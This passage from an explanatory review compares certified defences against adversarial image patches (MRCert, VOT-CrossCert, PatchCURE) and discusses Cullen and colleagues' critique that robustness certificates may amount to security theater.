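| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 16 pixels | VOT-CrossCert | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Not possible |
| 32 pixels | VOT-CrossCert | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

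For the larger patch, the last two columns rank the three defences in opposite orders. PatchCURE comes last on round-trip certified accuracy because it can't certify an image after a patch has changed its label.

In a test with actual attacks on 500 ImageNet images, using patches 32 pixels wide, PatchCURE returned the right label for 62.2% of the patched images and MRCert for 49.0%. But MRCert gave a correct and certified label for 24.8% of them, while PatchCURE certified none. PatchCURE is therefore the better choice for a user who wants the most correct answers. MRCert is more useful if a system acts automatically on certified answers and sends the rest to a person.

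MRCert's guarantee assumes that an input has at most one patch of the stated size and that the classifier labels the clean image correctly. Zhou and colleagues warn that if a defence mislabels the clean image, an attacked version may receive the same wrong label with a valid certificate, a greater risk for defences with low clean accuracy.

### Do certificates make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". They worry that a company that reads "guaranteed robustness" may neglect other protections, even though the guarantee covers only one kind of change, up to one size, and doesn't ensure that the label is right. They add that many certified radii are too small to rule out attacks that a person wouldn't notice.

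They also argue that certificates can help attackers. A certified radius marks a region that contains no adversarial examples, so an attacker who knows the radius can skip that region and search further out. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They are right that knowing the radius can speed up an attack, but it can't help an attacker succeed inside that radius. An attacker who has a copy of the model can also compute the radius, so keeping it secret protects only against attackers without a copy.

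Their claim that a certificate gives no information about whether an input has been attacked is correct when nothing limits the attacker. If the defender can justify a limit, a large enough radius makes the question less important, because the attack can't have changed the predicted label. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but point out that the label may still be wrong. The disagreement is mostly about whether defenders can justify a limit. The case for one is more convincing with Li's network intruder, who controls a known list of features, than with an attacker on photographs, who can switch to another norm or rotate the image.

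Cullen and colleagues consider the reply that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but think the language of guarantees could cancel the benefit by making users complacent. Another reply is that certificates are still a research tool for specialists, who understand their limits. They answer that specialists pass results on to managers and customers who may not understand those limits. Both answers criticise how people present and use certificates, and neither shows that the proofs are wrong.

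Within their limits, certificates also rule out attacks that nobody has invented yet, which tests with attacks can't do. Cullen and colleagues make this point when they contrast certificates with the reactive cycle of attack and repair.

They are less consistent about whether the radius measures an attacker's effort. In one passage they call it a reliable proxy for how much effort an attack takes and how easy it is to detect, and in another they reject this because attackers can exploit certificates. The radius gives a minimum size for a successful attack. The effort needed for an attack of that size depends on the attacker's method, and how visible the attack is depends on the data.

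Cullen and colleagues want researchers to report memory use, running time and the scope for parallel computing alongside certified radii, and to test on data closer to real uses. They cite VNN-COMP, an annual competition that compares the success rates and running times of neural network verifiers using shared code and prescribed hardware. The competition covers only methods that track ranges of values through a network, so there is still no equivalent test comparing these methods with randomized smoothing.
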